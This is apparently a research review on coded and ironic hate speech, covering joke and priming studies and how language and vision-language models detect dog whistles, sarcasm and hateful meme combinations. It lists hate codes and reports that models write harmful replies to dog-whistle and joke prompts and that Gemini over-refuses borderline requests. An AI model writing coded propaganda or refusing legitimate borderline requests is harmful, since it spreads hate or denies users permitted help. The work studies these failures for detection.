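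However, these studies don't isolate the effect of style. In the caption experiment, the joke and the open abuse also made different accusations, and people may think it is worse to call someone scum than to call them a convict. Schmid's humorous and serious memes had a similar mix of hateful elements but were different memes. A test that isolated the effect of a benign style would show the same scene with the same caption, once as a photograph and once as a children's cartoon. The closest evidence here is the remark about cartoonish memes, which came from a few interviews.

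### Whether jokes change what people do

Thomas Ford and Mark Ferguson proposed prejudiced norm theory in 2004 to explain how a joke could lead to discrimination. On this theory, a joke about a group signals that nobody needs to take the subject seriously. Listeners who go along with the joke infer that the people around them tolerate prejudice. Those who are already prejudiced then feel free to act on it, so the joke doesn't have to make anyone more prejudiced. In The Conversation's *Q: Why did the woman cross the road?*, Ford compares the rules about how to treat women to a rubber band that sexist humor stretches to include behavior that would normally fall outside it.

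Ford and colleagues tested the theory in 2008, and Discover's *NCBI ROFL* reprints their summary. In the first experiment, men read sexist jokes, sexist statements without humor, or neutral jokes, then said how much they would donate to a women's organization. Hostile sexism, meaning open antagonism toward women, predicted the amount only among men who had read the sexist jokes. In the second, men watched comedy skits and then cut the budgets of student organizations. Men who were more sexist cut more from the women's organization after sexist skits but not after neutral ones, apparently because they thought others would approve. In Newswise's *Sexist Humor No Laughing Matter, Researcher Says*, Ford calls sexist humor a "releaser" of prejudice.

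A simple equation helps to show what such a study measures:

outcome = a + b × attitude + c × message + d × (attitude × message)

The outcome might be the size of a budget cut. The attitude is how sexist the person already was, and the message is 1 for people who saw the sexist jokes and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient b measures how strongly the attitude predicts the outcome without the jokes, and d measures how much the jokes strengthen that relationship. The coefficient c measures the jokes' effect on someone whose attitude score is zero. Prejudiced norm theory is about d. If d is positive, the jokes can make prejudiced people discriminate more while leaving others unaffected.

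Ford's first experiment is especially informative because it included sexist statements without humor, and the comparison suggests that the joking form had an effect that sexist content alone did not. Unless the jokes and the statements made exactly the same claims, however, differences in content could also have contributed to the effect.

The effect also depends on the joke's target. In later experiments by Ford and colleagues, people with more anti-Muslim prejudice discriminated more against Muslims after anti-Muslim jokes, and jokes about gay people had a similar effect. Jokes about terrorists and racists did not. The theory can explain this because most people already consider hostility to terrorists acceptable, so there is no norm against it for a joke to weaken. This is a reason to design detectors that treat a joke about neo-Nazis differently from the same joke about immigrants.

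Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025, *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*) found no such release of prejudice in a preregistered experiment. They showed 384 people about a minute of either sexist comedy or equally offensive comedy on another subject, then measured benevolent sexism, the belief that women are delicate and need men's protection. Scores were essentially the same in both groups.

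This result counts against a broad claim that sexist comedy quickly makes audiences more sexist. But the study is a weak test of the theory, because Weber and colleagues compared group averages and did not test whether the clip had more effect on people who were already hostile to women (d in the equation). They also measured a belief, whereas Ford measured how people treated an organization. Weber and colleagues describe their result as strong evidence neither for nor against the theory.

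The same experiment found some evidence of harm to the people the jokes were about. After the sexist clip, women were less interested than men in taking a leadership role (a gap of 0.37 standard deviations), but there was no such gap after the other clip. The more direct comparison, between women who saw different clips, just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so the effect needs replication. *A Framework for Thinking about the (not-so-funny) Effects of Sexist Humor*, by Woodzicka and Ford, also treats distress among women as a separate harm from greater tolerance of sexism among men. A policy that covers only incitement would miss the harm to women.

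### Animal imagery

In 2018, H&M ran an advertisement showing a young Black boy in a sweatshirt printed with "coolest monkey in the jungle". *Dehumanization and Perceptions of Immoral Intergroup Behavior* cites the advertisement as part of a long history of likening Black people to apes. The phrase would be harmless on most children's clothes, and so would the photograph with a different sweatshirt. H&M apologized and withdrew the advertisement after a public outcry.

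*Not Yet Human* (Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2008) tested whether this association affects people who don't consciously know about it. In one experiment, 65 white male students sorted names and animal words by pressing keys. They were faster when stereotypically Black names shared a key with words for apes than with words for big cats. Only 9% said they had heard of a stereotype of Black people as apelike, while 94% knew the stereotype that Black people are violent. The violence stereotype doesn't easily explain the result, because other people had rated the big cats as more violent than the apes.

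Goff and colleagues next tested whether the association makes violence seem more acceptable. They flashed either ape words or big-cat words at 115 white male students, too briefly for them to notice. The students then saw a mug shot that made a suspect appear to be either Black or white, watched a video of police officers beating him, and rated how justified the beating was on a scale from 1 to 7. When the suspect appeared to be Black, the average rating was 3.88 after ape words and 2.90 after big-cat words. When he appeared to be white, the averages were 2.86 and 3.13. The students' own measured anti-Black bias didn't change the result, whereas the effect in Ford's experiments depended on existing prejudice.

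This is the closest of these experiments to Benesch's definition, because rating a beating as justified condones violence. But each group had only about 29 students, the combination of animal and race explained about 6% of the variation, and psychologists have struggled to replicate many results from this kind of priming. Goff and colleagues also used single words that nobody consciously saw. Viewers can see a cartoon, so they have a chance to reject it, but it also contains much more than one word.

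Goff and colleagues looked for the association between Black people and apes outside the laboratory, in newspaper coverage of 153 Philadelphia defendants who faced a possible death sentence between 1979 and 1999. Articles about Black defendants contained more words that readers associate with apes, and defendants whose coverage contained more of these words were more likely to receive the death penalty. The researchers adjusted for the severity of the crime and other factors, but this is still a correlation, and something else about a case could have influenced both the reporters and the jury.

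AI-made pictures of this kind already reach large audiences. The TikTok examples that Chu and colleagues reproduce had between 820,000 and 3.9 million views. The most viewed one, which used a gorilla to mock Black women, reached 3.9 million before it was taken down. View counts don't measure how the pictures affected viewers, but they do show that a platform can remove a picture too late to prevent most of the exposure.

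### The dispute over coded racial appeals

The political scientist Tali Mendelberg argued in 2001 that coded racial messages can persuade white American voters where explicit ones fail. Most voters accept a norm of racial equality, so they reject an appeal that openly violates it. A coded appeal avoids that rejection and still activates their racial attitudes, as Saul thinks the Willie Horton ad did. Political scientists call this racial priming. If the outcome in the equation above is support for a candidate, d should be large for coded messages and close to zero for explicit ones.

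In the largest study of the question at the time, Gregory Huber and John Lapinski did not find that coded racial appeals were better than explicit ones at making racial resentment influence people's opinions, even though people rejected the explicit appeals. Mendelberg (2008) responded in *Racial Priming Revived* by reviewing the wider literature, and argued that many other scholars had found effects.

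The design of the surveys may explain part of the difficulty. *Evolution of Experiments on Racial Priming*, a 2021 review chapter, lists the timing of questions about racial attitudes among the unresolved issues. If researchers ask about race just before they show an ad, they may prime everyone, including the people who see no racial message, and so hide the ad's effect. If they ask afterwards, the ad may change the answers. It is also hard to design a message that is racial enough to have an effect without viewers recognizing it as racial.

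Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek, in *The Changing Norms of Racial Political Rhetoric* (2018), offered a historical explanation for the failed replications. In four nationally representative survey experiments, racial attitudes strongly influenced political judgments whether the message was explicit or coded. Many people recognized the hostile content but were no longer angry or disturbed by it. If the norm against open hostility has weakened, speakers have less need for a code. Consistent with a weaker norm, Valentino, Newburg and Neuner found more racial rhetoric in 2016 in their analysis of presidential campaigns from 1984 onward.

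Huber and Lapinski's finding doesn't show that both kinds of message are powerful, though. If racial attitudes already mattered so much that neither message added anything, they would also predict people's judgments equally well under both. In the equation, b would be large and d small.

*The "Racist Card"*, a conference paper, offers a rival explanation for why exposing a code no longer seems to work. It suggests that accusations of racism have lost political power. On that view, voters may still believe in racial equality but no longer trust the people who tell them that a message violates it.

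Either explanation weakens Saul's claim that a covert dog whistle stops working when somebody points it out. A platform that labels a post to explain its hostile meaning can't assume the label will cancel the post's effect. These experiments also don't justify a general rule that coded hostility is more or less harmful than open hostility. They measured American voters' opinions of candidates and policies, and didn't test the effect of a cartoon spreading in a frightened town.

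## How well language models recognise dog whistles and ironic hate

Language models catch most openly hateful posts, but they are much less reliable when the hatred is sarcastic. In *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) tested this with 479 posts about Greeks, Jews and Israelis, and immigrants from Ekşi Sözlük, a large Turkish discussion site. Three native speakers labeled each post separately for hate and sarcasm, so the test includes both harmless and hateful sarcasm. In one harmless post, somebody answered a thread asking whether the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world by saying that minibus and taxi drivers do. People writing hateful sarcasm are more likely to pretend to praise or welcome a group.

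Metin and Keküllüoğlu trained small classifiers on existing Turkish hate speech data and also tested two general-purpose models, giving them only instructions and a definition of hate speech. The table shows one of the better classifiers and both general-purpose models. The false-positive rates are calculated from the precision, recall and post counts they report.

| Detector | Recall, plain hate | Recall, sarcastic hate | False-positive rate, plain posts | False-positive rate, sarcastic posts |
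|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk (trained classifier) | 79% | 37% | about 15% | about 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 82% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 76% | 42% | 60% |

The trained classifier missed most of the sarcastic hate. The general models caught most of it but also flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm, which was often political criticism. GPT-4.1's F1 fell from 0.90 on plain posts to 0.67 on sarcastic ones. That is only slightly better than the 0.64 a detector would score by flagging every sarcastic post, since nearly half of them were hateful. Llama-3.3 scored below that baseline, at 0.62.

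Metin and Keküllüoğlu picked threads where hostility was likely, so the harmless posts are probably harder to judge than most sarcasm online. They didn't measure how well people do on the same task, though their three annotators agreed reasonably well before discussing the posts (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 for hate and 0.66 for sarcasm, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may do better, but they most need to improve at judging harmless sarcasm, since GPT-4.1 already caught most of the hateful sarcasm.

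Sarcasm alone has also been difficult to detect. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes SarcasmBench, a 2024 comparison in which eleven large models did worse than smaller models trained for the task. GPT-4 was the best of the eleven. According to *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), sarcasm detection also gets worse on "outer-circle" English, the varieties used in countries such as India where English is mainly a second language. Even a perfect sarcasm detector would solve only part of the problem, because it would still have to distinguish the taxi driver joke from mock praise.

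### One word, three difficulties

Sarcasm can change the meaning of a whole sentence, while a dog whistle may depend on a single word. "Cosmopolitan" usually means worldly, but some antisemites use it to mean Jewish. A detector has to know this hostile meaning and judge whether a particular writer intends it or readers will hear it, though in most cases neither is true. It also has to notice when users switch to a new code. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of people shortening the word to "cosmos", which a detector that knows only "cosmopolitan" would miss.

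A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others, so a single score for "dog whistle detection" is hard to interpret.

### Knowing the code

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, built the glossary that most later work uses. It has 340 English terms, mostly from the United States, with over 1,000 variants. Each entry gives the hidden meaning, the kind of person who uses the term, and a real example. To test whether GPT-3 knew the terms, they asked it to complete sentences such as '"cosmopolitan" means...' and checked 5,760 answers by hand. Some prompts defined "dog whistle" or added the word "secretly" before "means".

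de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, ran a similar test with a newer model, Llama-3.3-70B, on the private vocabulary of two extremist forums. One is for incels, a misogynistic subculture of men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, and the other is the white supremacist site Stormfront. Sociologists who study these groups judged the model's definitions.

| Model and terms | Information in the prompt | Correct meanings |
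|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, glossary terms | The term alone | 8.5% |
| GPT-3, glossary terms | A definition of "dog whistle" and the word "secretly" | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.3, incel terms | A definition of in-group language | 44.7% |
| Llama-3.3, incel terms | Full instructions and ten posts that use the term | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.3, Stormfront terms | Full instructions and ten posts that use the term | 73.5% |

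GPT-3 often explained a coded term correctly only when the prompt hinted at a hidden meaning. A wrong answer to a prompt without such a hint is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information. GPT-3 also explained terms from formal politics correctly more often (56% of answers) than internet slang (29%).

The example posts gave the model information about the forum vocabulary that it seems to have lacked. They helped less on Stormfront, perhaps because its members use more acronyms and symbols. Ten posts containing the initials of a Klan slogan may never spell out the slogan. The posts can also be misleading. The incel-forum term "apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten sampled posts were about real helicopters.

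In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and a small Llama model to classify reports of antisemitic incidents. Adding definitions to the prompt helped most with incidents of hateful rhetoric, such as classical antisemitic tropes, while labelled examples helped more with physical acts such as assault.

A detector that doesn't recognize a dog whistle will score its literal meaning. Mendelsohn and colleagues showed this by filling the blank in 237 hateful sentence templates with an ordinary group name, a slur or a dog whistle. They scored the results with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector from Google that is now being retired. The sentences with dog whistles received the lowest toxicity scores. Surprisingly, those with slurs scored lower on average than those with ordinary group names,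 possibly because the detector didn't recognize some slurs as names for people. The result for dog whistles is partly an artifact of the method, because "I hate cosmopolitans" is a milder sentence if the writer means people who travel a lot.

### Deciding whether this use is coded

Consider three invented sentences:

- "Two cosmopolitans and a beer, please."
- "The cosmopolitan elite has forgotten towns like ours."
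- "When he says 'cosmopolitan', he means Jews."

Any competent model can recognize the cocktail. The complaint about the elite might be antisemitic or ordinary resentment of rich people in big cities, and the words alone aren't enough to tell which. The last sentence uses the coded meaning to expose it.

When Mendelsohn and colleagues briefly tested GPT-4 on an ambiguous sentence from a 2019 speech by Senator Josh Hawley, it correctly explained the antisemitic meaning. But the prompt told the model to identify "the dogwhistle" in the message, which assumed there was one. The test therefore showed that GPT-4 knew the code, but didn't measure whether it could tell a coded use from an innocent one.

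*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested people as well as models, and included innocent uses of coded terms. Of the 100 test sentences, 50 contained a dog whistle, 25 used a glossary term innocently and 25 contained no glossary term. The 62 crowd workers were right 66.8% of the time about whether a sentence contained a dog whistle. GPT-4 was right 85.0% of the time without examples, and Gemini 86.7% with a few examples in the prompt. The gap was wider when they had to give the hidden meaning, which the workers got right 47.3% of the time and Gemini 73.5%.

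These models clearly beat untrained people, though experts or members of the targeted groups might do much better than crowd workers. But the test barely measures whether a model can tell if a particular use of a term is coded or innocent. A simple word list made from the same glossary would also beat the crowd workers, even though it ignores context. It would flag all 50 coded sentences and wrongly flag the 25 innocent uses, so it would be right 75% of the time.

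To build a larger dataset, Kruk and colleagues searched Reddit comments and US congressional speeches for glossary terms, found about 7 million passages and sampled 100,000 of them. They gave GPT-4 a term and ten passages that contained it, and asked it to pick out the coded uses. They also told it the term's hidden meaning, which made the task easier. They ran each task three times and kept only the passages on which GPT-4's answers agreed. This produced 16,550 coded examples of 298 dog whistles.

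When they checked 400 of these by hand, 85.3% were correct. About 4% more were coded but had a different hostile meaning from the glossary's. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a code for Muslims, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals. In most of the remaining errors, as in the sentence that exposes "cosmopolitan", the speaker was discussing the prejudice rather than appealing to it. A model that knows the code can therefore still mistake criticism of it for use.

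### Keeping up with new codes

A model can't look up a term that nobody has listed, so Sasse and colleagues tested whether software could find unlisted dog whistles, starting from a fifth of the known ones. Their system, EarShot, converts every post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the posts most similar to those containing known dog whistles and extracts likely new ones from them. If people began to complain about "the cosmos elite", EarShot might match those posts to older ones about "the cosmopolitan elite".

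They scored the systems with F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision because a person has to review every suggestion:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

On Reddit posts that all contained dog whistles, EarShot had a precision of 20.3% and a recall of 56.3%. It scored 23.3 out of 100, compared with 5.9 for the best older method. On a more realistic sample of 7 million tweets, the best-scoring version of EarShot scored 4.6. It found 1.5% of the dog whistles, and a tenth of its suggestions were right. Another version found 60%, but a reviewer would have had to read more than 100 suggestions for each real dog whistle.

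Even this sample made the task easier than it would be in practice, since one tweet in seven contained a known term. However, Sasse and colleagues counted a suggestion as correct only if it was already in the glossary, so a real dog whistle that the glossary lacked would have counted as an error. They also used small models from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones might do considerably better. The kinds of code that EarShot missed are probably more informative than the exact scores. It missed every emoji code, including the glass of milk that white supremacists use, and had trouble with recent terms such as "jogger", which acquired a racist meaning in 2020.

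### Word lists, glossaries and context

A word list that includes "cosmopolitan" flags cocktail recipes, while one that leaves it out misses the antisemitic uses. Both miss the variant "cosmos". False alarms can be very common. Kruk and colleagues sampled 100,000 passages that would all trigger a word list, and GPT-4 confirmed only about one in six as coded. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because their strict rule also discarded some real coded uses.

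Better word lists solve only part of this problem. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, started with more than 21,000 entries from existing lists of abusive words and kept 19 that have both an innocent and a hostile meaning, such as "snowflake". They recorded 117 separate meanings for these words, so a detector can compare a sentence with each meaning. But they excluded words of fewer than four characters, which rules out 88 and "soy", an insult for supposedly effeminate men. They also required each word to appear in newspapers before 1965, which excludes most internet coinages. *Explain the Flag* (2026) takes its terms from Wiktionary, which volunteers can update, but Wiktionary's entries can also lag behind recent changes, especially when a group reclaims an insult.

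The most promising use of a glossary is to retrieve the relevant entry and give it to a language model along with the post. With the code's meaning supplied, the model only has to determine how the writer uses it. This is essentially how Kruk and colleagues built their dataset, and the forum results suggest adding recent posts that contain the term. But extra context can also increase false positives. When de Kock and colleagues tested whether a model could identify words from a forum's private vocabulary, adding posts from the forum generally raised recall and lowered precision. They suggest that information about where the posts came from may have made the model more likely to classify ordinary words as extremist ones.

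There is less evidence on how information about the speaker or the rest of the thread affects recognition, although Henderson and McCready's account of dog whistles implies that it should matter a great deal. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) points out that most hate speech research judges posts without any context. Latent Hatred, a common source of test material, contains 22,056 tweets from US extremist accounts. *When to Invoke* (2026) notes that 6,346 of them are implicitly hateful, each with a written statement of what it implies. Researchers can use those statements to check whether a model understood an insult, but not whether seeing the thread would have changed the model's judgement.

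### When the model writes the reply

Recognising coded language also matters for models that generate text, because a model that misses the code may write propaganda on request. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, put dog whistles and openly abusive terms into the same 50 prompt templates and tested ten models. On average, 16.7% of replies to prompts with dog whistles were harmful, compared with 3.8% for prompts with openly abusive terms.

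This fourfold difference probably overstates the effect, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the two sets of replies by different rules. It counted both open and implied hostility as harmful after a dog whistle, but only open hostility after an abusive term. Most of the harmful replies to dog whistles contained implied hostility.

Larger models were no safer. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 gave harmful replies to 19.8% of the dog whistle prompts, compared with 16.8% for the 8-billion version. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger model may understand the hidden meaning better and then write a reply that matches it. If so, teaching a model more dog whistles without also training it to refuse could make it more harmful.

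Requests for humor produced harmful replies most often, at 21.5% for dog whistles compared with 11.8% for requests for an opinion. With openly abusive terms, the rates were 9.6% and 0.9%. The difference in grading can't explain this pattern, because the same rule applied to jokes and opinions within each set. The pattern suggests that a joking format weakens a model's safeguards even when the hateful term is explicit.

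## Tests with a harmless picture and a harmless caption

Many hateful posts are memes, so a detector has to judge a picture and its caption together. Facebook released a test of this ability in 2020. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) explain it with a mild example in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*. The caption "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment and a photograph of a skunk is harmless, but together they make an insult.

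To create the test's benign counterparts, annotators looked for a replacement picture and a replacement caption that would each make a given hateful meme harmless. In the skunk example, they could replace the skunk with roses, or keep the skunk and change the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell". A detector that has only learned to associate a phrase or an animal with hate will get these harmless versions wrong.

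Kiela and colleagues started from more than a million images in public American Facebook groups. They removed memes with slurs, because the caption alone would show that they were hateful, and rebuilt the rest with licensed stock photographs. Trained annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each of the final 10,000 memes. Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

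| Who or what judged the memes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model that saw only the picture | 52% |
| Model that saw only the caption | 59% |
| Best model that saw both | 65% |
| People | 85% |

The counterparts make shortcuts harder but don't rule them out. Hateful combinations made up 40% of the test, while harmless memes with a replaced picture made up only 20%. A detector that recognised every caption from a hateful meme could ignore the pictures and classify about 80% of the memes correctly. The caption-only model scored far below that, but newer models might come closer.

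GPT-5.5, a much more recent model, has a macro-F1 of 71.7 on these memes without special training. Macro-F1 is roughly comparable to accuracy on a balanced test, so this score is still well below the human one. But some of the memes refer to old television shows and other niche subjects, so a wrong answer may only mean that the model didn't recognize the reference.

Later tests often paired a picture with a question to a chatbot. In many, the question described the danger, so a model could refuse without looking at the picture. VLSBench, a test set from 2024, removed the unsafe-looking words from its questions. But all its items are unsafe, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

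Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026), in *VLSU*, show how misleading this can be by running the same models on VLSBench and on their own test, which includes harmless items. Phi-3.5V, a small open model, was right on 91% of VLSBench but only 56% of the new test. OpenAI's o1 was right on 19% of VLSBench and 83% of the new test.

### One picture with two captions

In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Anisha Saha and colleagues built a test called MuPHI to see whether models can work out a harmful meaning that takes no obscure knowledge to understand. One picture shows a person eating with chopsticks. The caption "lunch break" is harmless, but "strange food tastes" turns the picture into mockery of East Asian food.

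MuPHI has 659 harmful and 971 harmless items. The harmful ones cover hate speech, physical harm, pornography and fraud. They come from an older collection of picture descriptions and captions that are each harmless on their own. Saha and colleagues generated the pictures and printed the captions on them. They then had a language model write harmless captions for the same pictures. Two annotators reviewed every item and rejected those whose meaning was ambiguous or depended on a particular culture.

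They tested GPT-5.5 and six open models, which anyone can download, on 48 harmful and 48 harmless items. Each model classified the items under three sets of instructions. The table shows the macro-F1 scores and the averages calculated from them.

| Instructions | Six open models, range | Six open models, average | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict and explain it | 45.9 to 67.3 | 53.4 | 81.1 |
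| Reason step by step first | 48.3 to 62.2 | 54.9 | 81.2 |
| Describe the picture and the caption separately first | 63.2 to 75.6 | 70.9 | 77.7 |

The open models did badly under the plain instructions because they flagged between 52% and 85% of the harmless items, though they also caught at least 87.5% of the harmful ones. GPT-5.5 caught only 73% of the harmful items but flagged just 5 of the 48 harmless ones. The instructions may have contributed to the false alarms. They described each model as an expert in detecting implicit harm and asked for "the exact cross-modal harm mechanism", which suggests that there is one.

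Describing the parts separately helped all six open models. It made GPT-5.5 slightly worse, although the 3.4-point drop was only three more wrong answers out of 96. On the Hateful Memes data, the same instructions raised the open models' average by only about two points, and three of the six got worse. A company should therefore test this technique on its own model and material before using it.

### Perceiving the parts and binding them

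To recognise harm in a combination, a model has to perceive both parts and then bind them, that is, use each part to interpret the other. One of MuPHI's harmful items shows two $100 bills coming out of a machine, with the caption "look like a million bucks". A model that perceives the parts will recognise the banknotes, read the caption and know that the idiom means looking wonderful.

Binding the picture to the caption takes several more steps. The banknotes give the reader a reason to take "a million bucks" literally. The machine then seems to be printing the money, which would be counterfeiting. The caption presents this as desirable, so the picture and caption together make light of a crime.

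One open model described the banknotes correctly and explained the idiom, but called the machine a "neutral device handling currency" and judged the picture and caption together to be harmless. Another model, which Saha and colleagues had trained to imitate written explanations, did infer that the user could print money, but then praised the picture for its message of financial success.

To see how common such failures are, Saha and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini compare the open models' explanations with ones that people had corrected. The models described the picture and the caption adequately in at least 87.5% of cases, but correctly explained why the pair was harmful or harmless in only 52% to 76%.

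This is decent evidence that the open models have more trouble with binding than with perception. However, the judge was a language model, and the "right reason" depends on accepting the label, so someone who took the banknote picture as a joke about being rich would also fail.

The banknote example also isn't typical of the open models' mistakes. Under the plain instructions, they rarely missed a harmful pair, and their usual error was to label a harmless one harmful. That can be a binding failure too, because a model may detect something sensitive in the picture but fail to account for the caption that makes it innocent.

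### Whether the verdict changes with the caption

If a model binds the parts, its verdict should change when a harmless caption replaces a harmful one. The flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which the verdict changes at all. It also counts changes in the wrong direction, so Saha and colleagues report a stricter measure:

correct flip rate = matched pairs with both verdicts right / all matched pairs

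A perfect detector would have a correct flip rate of 100%, and one that flagged everything would have a rate of zero. Tossing a coin for each item would give 25%, because the guesses for both items in a pair have to be right. The highest rate was 35% on 457 pairs from MuPHI, and 25% on 1,050 pairs from Hateful Memes, where the caption stays the same and the picture changes.

These rates are hard to reconcile with the macro-F1 scores, though. If a detector is right on 75% of a balanced test made up of matched pairs, at most half of the pairs contain a mistake, even when every mistake falls in a different pair. The correct flip rate must therefore be at least 50%. Two of the open models scored above 75 on MuPHI when they described the parts first, yet no correct flip rate exceeded 35%. The 457 pairs may have been harder than the 96 test items, or the two measurements may have differed in some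 other way.

The correct flip rate is still worth requesting from detector vendors, because a detector can't raise it by flagging indiscriminately. But the low values here are weaker evidence of a binding failure than they first appear to be.

### Training on verdicts and on reasons

The usual way to improve a detector is to train it on labelled examples. This works very well on new items from the same collection but badly on items from other collections. Saha and colleagues trained three kinds of detector on MuPHI, then tested them on MuPHI and on three collections of real memes, Hateful Memes and two others covering COVID-19 and politics.

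| Detector trained on MuPHI | Macro-F1 on MuPHI | Average on the three other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model | 91.6 | 59.6 |
| Pro-Cap, a method designed for hateful memes | 89.6 | 41.8 |
| RGCL, another method designed for hateful memes | 90.2 | 37.7 |

After training, the small Qwen model outscored GPT-5.5 on MuPHI by about ten points. Its score on Hateful Memes was only 58.7, so it probably hadn't become better at understanding harmful memes.

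Saha and colleagues then tried rewarding the reasoning as well as the verdict. In their method, called Compositional Harm Interpretation Learning (CHIL), a model first learns from labels. It then makes eight attempts at each item, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt consists of written reasoning and a verdict, and its reward is

R = V + 0.4 × c × s

where V is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The reasoning score s runs from 0 to 1, and c is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0.25 if it is wrong. A correct verdict therefore earns between 1 and 1.4, and a wrong one between −1 and −0.9, so an eloquent argument can't make up for a wrong answer.

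A small language model scores the reasoning. It checks that the argument connects something specific in the picture with specific words, uses only evidence that the tested model has already described, and leads to the verdict. It receives the caption and the written reasoning but not the picture, so it can't check whether the description is true.

For models trained on three collections other than Hateful Memes, CHIL raised macro-F1 on unfamiliar collections by an average of 2.5 points. Scores rose in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models. Models trained on Hateful Memes got worse in seven of nine comparisons. Saha and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels in Hateful Memes may be responsible, since teaching a model to justify its labels could also teach it to justify mistaken ones.

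The gain doesn't seem to come from rewarding the reasoning, either. For three models trained on MuPHI, adding a reward for reasoning to the reward for the verdict changed the average score on other collections by between −1.5 and +0.1 points. It did improve the explanations, especially of why a pair was harmful, which may help human moderators check the verdicts.

Training a model only to imitate good explanations worked less well than training it on labels, and lowered macro-F1 on MuPHI by about ten points. The model that praised the banknote machine was trained this way. It had learned the form of an explanation but not which inference to draw.

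### Apple's test with borderline cases

Palaskar and colleagues at Apple built a larger test, VLSU, from 8,187 real photographs, each paired with a message that a user might send to a chatbot. People labelled the photograph alone, the message alone and the combination as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers educational or informative discussion of a sensitive subject, which a model should answer with some care.

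Labelling the picture, the caption and the combination separately makes it easy to find pairs in which both parts are safe but the combination isn't. For example, a photograph of a rooftop and an idle remark about wondering how it feels to fall are each harmless, but together they suggest that someone may be considering suicide. Palaskar and colleagues compared five models in detail. Accuracy was around 90% when both parts and the combination were unsafe, but only about 20% to 55% when two safe parts combined into something unsafe. Some models therefore did worse than the 33% expected from guessing randomly among the three possible labels, presumably because they tended to classify a combination as safe when both parts were safe.

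The open models did nearly the opposite on MuPHI, where they flagged too much. The two results are compatible if the models rely heavily on superficial cues and the instructions determine whether they flag too much or too little. Palaskar and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they tested how Gemini 1.5 responds to users. Under instructions that emphasised harmlessness, it refused 62.4% of borderline requests and 90.8% of unsafe ones. Under instructions that emphasised helpfulness, the rates fell to 10.4% and 53.9%. The instructions changed how cautious the model was about both kinds of request, but didn't make it much better at telling them apart.

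Of the 17 models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best F1 for separating unsafe combinations from the rest, at 74.6. People scored 91, but that figure is somewhat inflated because each annotator's label counted toward the majority vote that served as the correct answer. The models tested are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

As on MuPHI, the weaker models did better when a prompt made them assess each part before the combination. GPT-4o's F1 on the three-way task rose from 45.8 to 54.4, while the scores of Gemini 2.5 and a larger Qwen model fell by about a point. The two studies suggest that separate descriptions help weaker models do something that stronger ones already do unprompted.

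VLSU also gives a rough estimate of how often binding is the problem. In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had classified the photograph and the message correctly when it saw each separately. In the rest, it had misjudged at least one of them, so better binding alone might not have fixed the error.

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a higher figure when they read 200 unsafe replies from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. In 37% of the replies, the model seemed to overlook the risk in the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the risky object but didn't connect it with safety. For example, it recognised a firearm and then gave advice about swapping its parts.

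The 34% and 63% figures differ partly because the two studies define errors about the picture differently. Xiao and colleagues count a model as having perceived a gun if it mentions one, but the model may still misjudge how dangerous the photograph is, which VLSU would count as an error about the picture. Also, half of the replies Xiao and colleagues read involved pictures that were unsafe by themselves. Both studies support working on perception as well as binding, but neither reliably measures how much each contributes.

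Xiao and colleagues also found that the same model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the danger was in the text, but only 53.3% when it was in the picture. They then recorded how openly harmful text changed the model's internal activity, and added that change while the model processed risky combinations of picture and text. This made the model more likely to refuse them, which suggests that it already has a working mechanism for refusal that a danger in a picture often fails to trigger.

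### Shortcuts in the tests themselves

Even on a test with matched pairs, a model can score well while ignoring one of the parts. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts in five public test sets and found one in each. They mostly used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

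In all five sets, the picture alone was a strong clue to the answer. In one of them, a classifier using only basic color statistics could separate the harmful items from the harmless ones perfectly. To remove this clue, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues paired each of 198 photographs with both a harmful question and a harmless one. When they then replaced every photograph with a plain gray image, the probe still scored 0.96, because the wording of the questions revealed the answer. Removing the pairs that contained obvious danger words didn't help.

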